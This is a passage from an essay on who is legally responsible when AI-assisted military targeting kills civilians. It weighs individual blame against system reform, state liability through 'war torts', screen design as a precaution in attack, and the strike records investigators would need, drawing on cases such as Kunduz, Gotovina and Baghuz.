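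Ames is in a similar position, because he has formal authority over a process he can barely influence. The Cove describes the same problem from the side of a commander, who is responsible for recommendations he did not build or review and cannot fully audit. Punishing Ames would not improve the next officer's decisions, because that officer would have the same screen and the same 20 seconds.

The opposite danger is that nobody is held responsible. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem", in which a system's behaviour reflects the choices of many people, from its design to its use. Cole can blame the analyst, the analyst can blame the review rules, the general can blame the campaign plan, and the company can point to its contract. Criticism of the whole system may give each of them an excuse. The commander's approval is often the last chance to stop a strike, and an officer who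 expects to answer for it personally has a reason to examine it more carefully.

Hathaway argues that prosecuting more individuals will not reduce errors that come from faulty systems, and that States should have to correct systems that repeatedly produce the same mistakes. (Khan took no part in these reform proposals because of her role as a journalist.) Her argument is persuasive about Ames but less so about the general, whose target rate is part of the faulty system. If generals expected prosecution for reckless target rates, they might set lower ones.

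The dispute arises partly because people treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided. Evidence against the general does not make Cole any less aware that the review was empty. In practice, though, investigators have limited time, and a defence lawyer can use every institutional failure to raise doubt about an individual. Kunduz gives some support to the fear that spreading blame will dilute it, since no criminal court examined the military's explanation. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the lack of charges "simply put, inexplicable", but the case does not show that a court would have convicted anyone.

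### Compensation without a guilty person

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a way to compensate victims without settling who was to blame. In 2016 she suggested that States should be liable for "war torts" (civil wrongs for which the wrongdoer owes compensation) when autonomous weapons commit serious violations of the law of armed conflict, even if no individual is criminally liable. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts of war. Under her later proposal, the families of those killed in the workshop would not have to prove that the intelligence work was unreasonable, as they would under Lubin's duty of care.

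Her proposal would also give armies a reason to improve working conditions. Ames's headquarters makes 90 mistaken strikes a year and Brandt's makes 30. If the army paid the same amount for each mistaken strike, it would pay three times as much for Ames's headquarters as for Brandt's, even if every officer in both had acted reasonably.

States would have to agree to such a scheme, and a rich State might treat the payments as an acceptable cost of fighting quickly. Payments could also replace criminal investigations. But Pacholska notes that States already compensate victims without admitting legal responsibility, even for obvious violations. Those payments carry much the same risk and give victims no right to the money.

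### Procurement and screen settings as precautions

A more preventive approach would treat the choice and design of software as precautions in attack. A paper published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) lends this some support by calling for processes within armies that help commanders take precautions with due diligence. Blanchard and Bruun also favour workflows that require staff to verify a system's outputs at relevant stages of targeting. Neither source establishes that article 57 already makes a screen's design a legal precaution.

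The argument is strongest for settings that a force can change during a war. If a photograph's date is in the database but hidden on the screen, displaying it is a feasible way to improve verification. The argument is weaker for purchases, because the duty to verify targets does not oblige a force to buy better equipment. But a force has little excuse if it renews a contract during a campaign knowing that the display hides contrary evidence.

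Critics could object that courts would judge software engineers with hindsight. A warning that prevents one error may clutter the screen and cause another. A court could limit this problem by considering only what tests and earlier strikes had revealed, and whether the force corrected a known fault when it could.

According to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2024), Hathaway proposes that the proportionality assessment should take account of past performance, so that a force whose strikes cause far more harm than it predicted receives a smaller margin of error in future. If a force predicted 100 civilian deaths over 50 strikes and caused 300, a commander who now receives a forecast of two deaths should perhaps plan for six. The proposal depends on honest counting, because a force that never investigates deaths would appear to forecast well. Correcting the forecast also would not reveal that a building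 is a workshop, so a force would need a similar record of mistaken identifications.

### The records an investigator would need

To judge Ames, Cole and the general separately, an investigator would have to reconstruct what each of them could see and change. The military and the company would need to preserve the following records:

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the screen, including warnings and the age of the evidence | What the commander could see |
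| Times at which the file arrived, someone opened each item and someone approved it | Whether anyone had time to check, and used it |
| Rejections, overrides and any consequences for the officers who made them | Whether saying no was a real option |
| The model version, score threshold and source data on that day | Whether the software or its settings had changed |
| The length of the queue, the target rate and the name of whoever set the deadline | Who created the time pressure |
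| Review instructions, training records and reports of earlier errors | Who knew that the review was nominal |
| Design requirements, test results and warnings from the supplier | Whether the army or the company chose a known fault |

The Cove proposes that after each AI-derived strike, units record the model, its confidence score, the steps taken to verify the target and any concerns about the training data. These records would help an investigator judge the recommendation, but they would not explain why Ames had only 20 seconds. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues for documenting decisions across a system's whole life cycle, in a form independent reviewers can use.

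Records can be misleading without context. At the ICTY's trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, prosecutors produced his order to attack the city of Knin, which seemed to treat the whole city as a target. According to Corn, the artillery commander testified that staff had already identified military objectives in the city, and that he had understood the order to mean those objectives. A log entry reading "accepted after 18 seconds" could mislead in the same way if another officer had spent an hour on the file that morning.

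The people involved in a strike should not control the evidence about it. After a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, the ground unit that ordered it also assessed the civilian casualties. Hathaway and Khan quote a message an analyst wrote in a secure chat at the time: "We just dropped on 50 women and children." When the strike became public two years later, Central Command counted four civilians among the dead and left another 60 unclassified. A reviewer who saw only the unit's assessment might never have learned of the message.

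Secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than storage to keeping a copy of each screen. If each copy took 2 megabytes, 5,000 targets a day would need about 10 gigabytes, but the records could reveal sources and weaknesses in the software. Cleared investigators from outside the chain of command could examine the records without publishing them, provided the contract also gave the investigators access to the company's logs.

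Corn asks whether a court should ever hold a refusal to provide such evidence against the accused. That would be unfair to Ames if the army withheld the logs without his consent, since they might be his best defence. Holding the refusal against the State would be easier to justify, because the State decides what to record and release.
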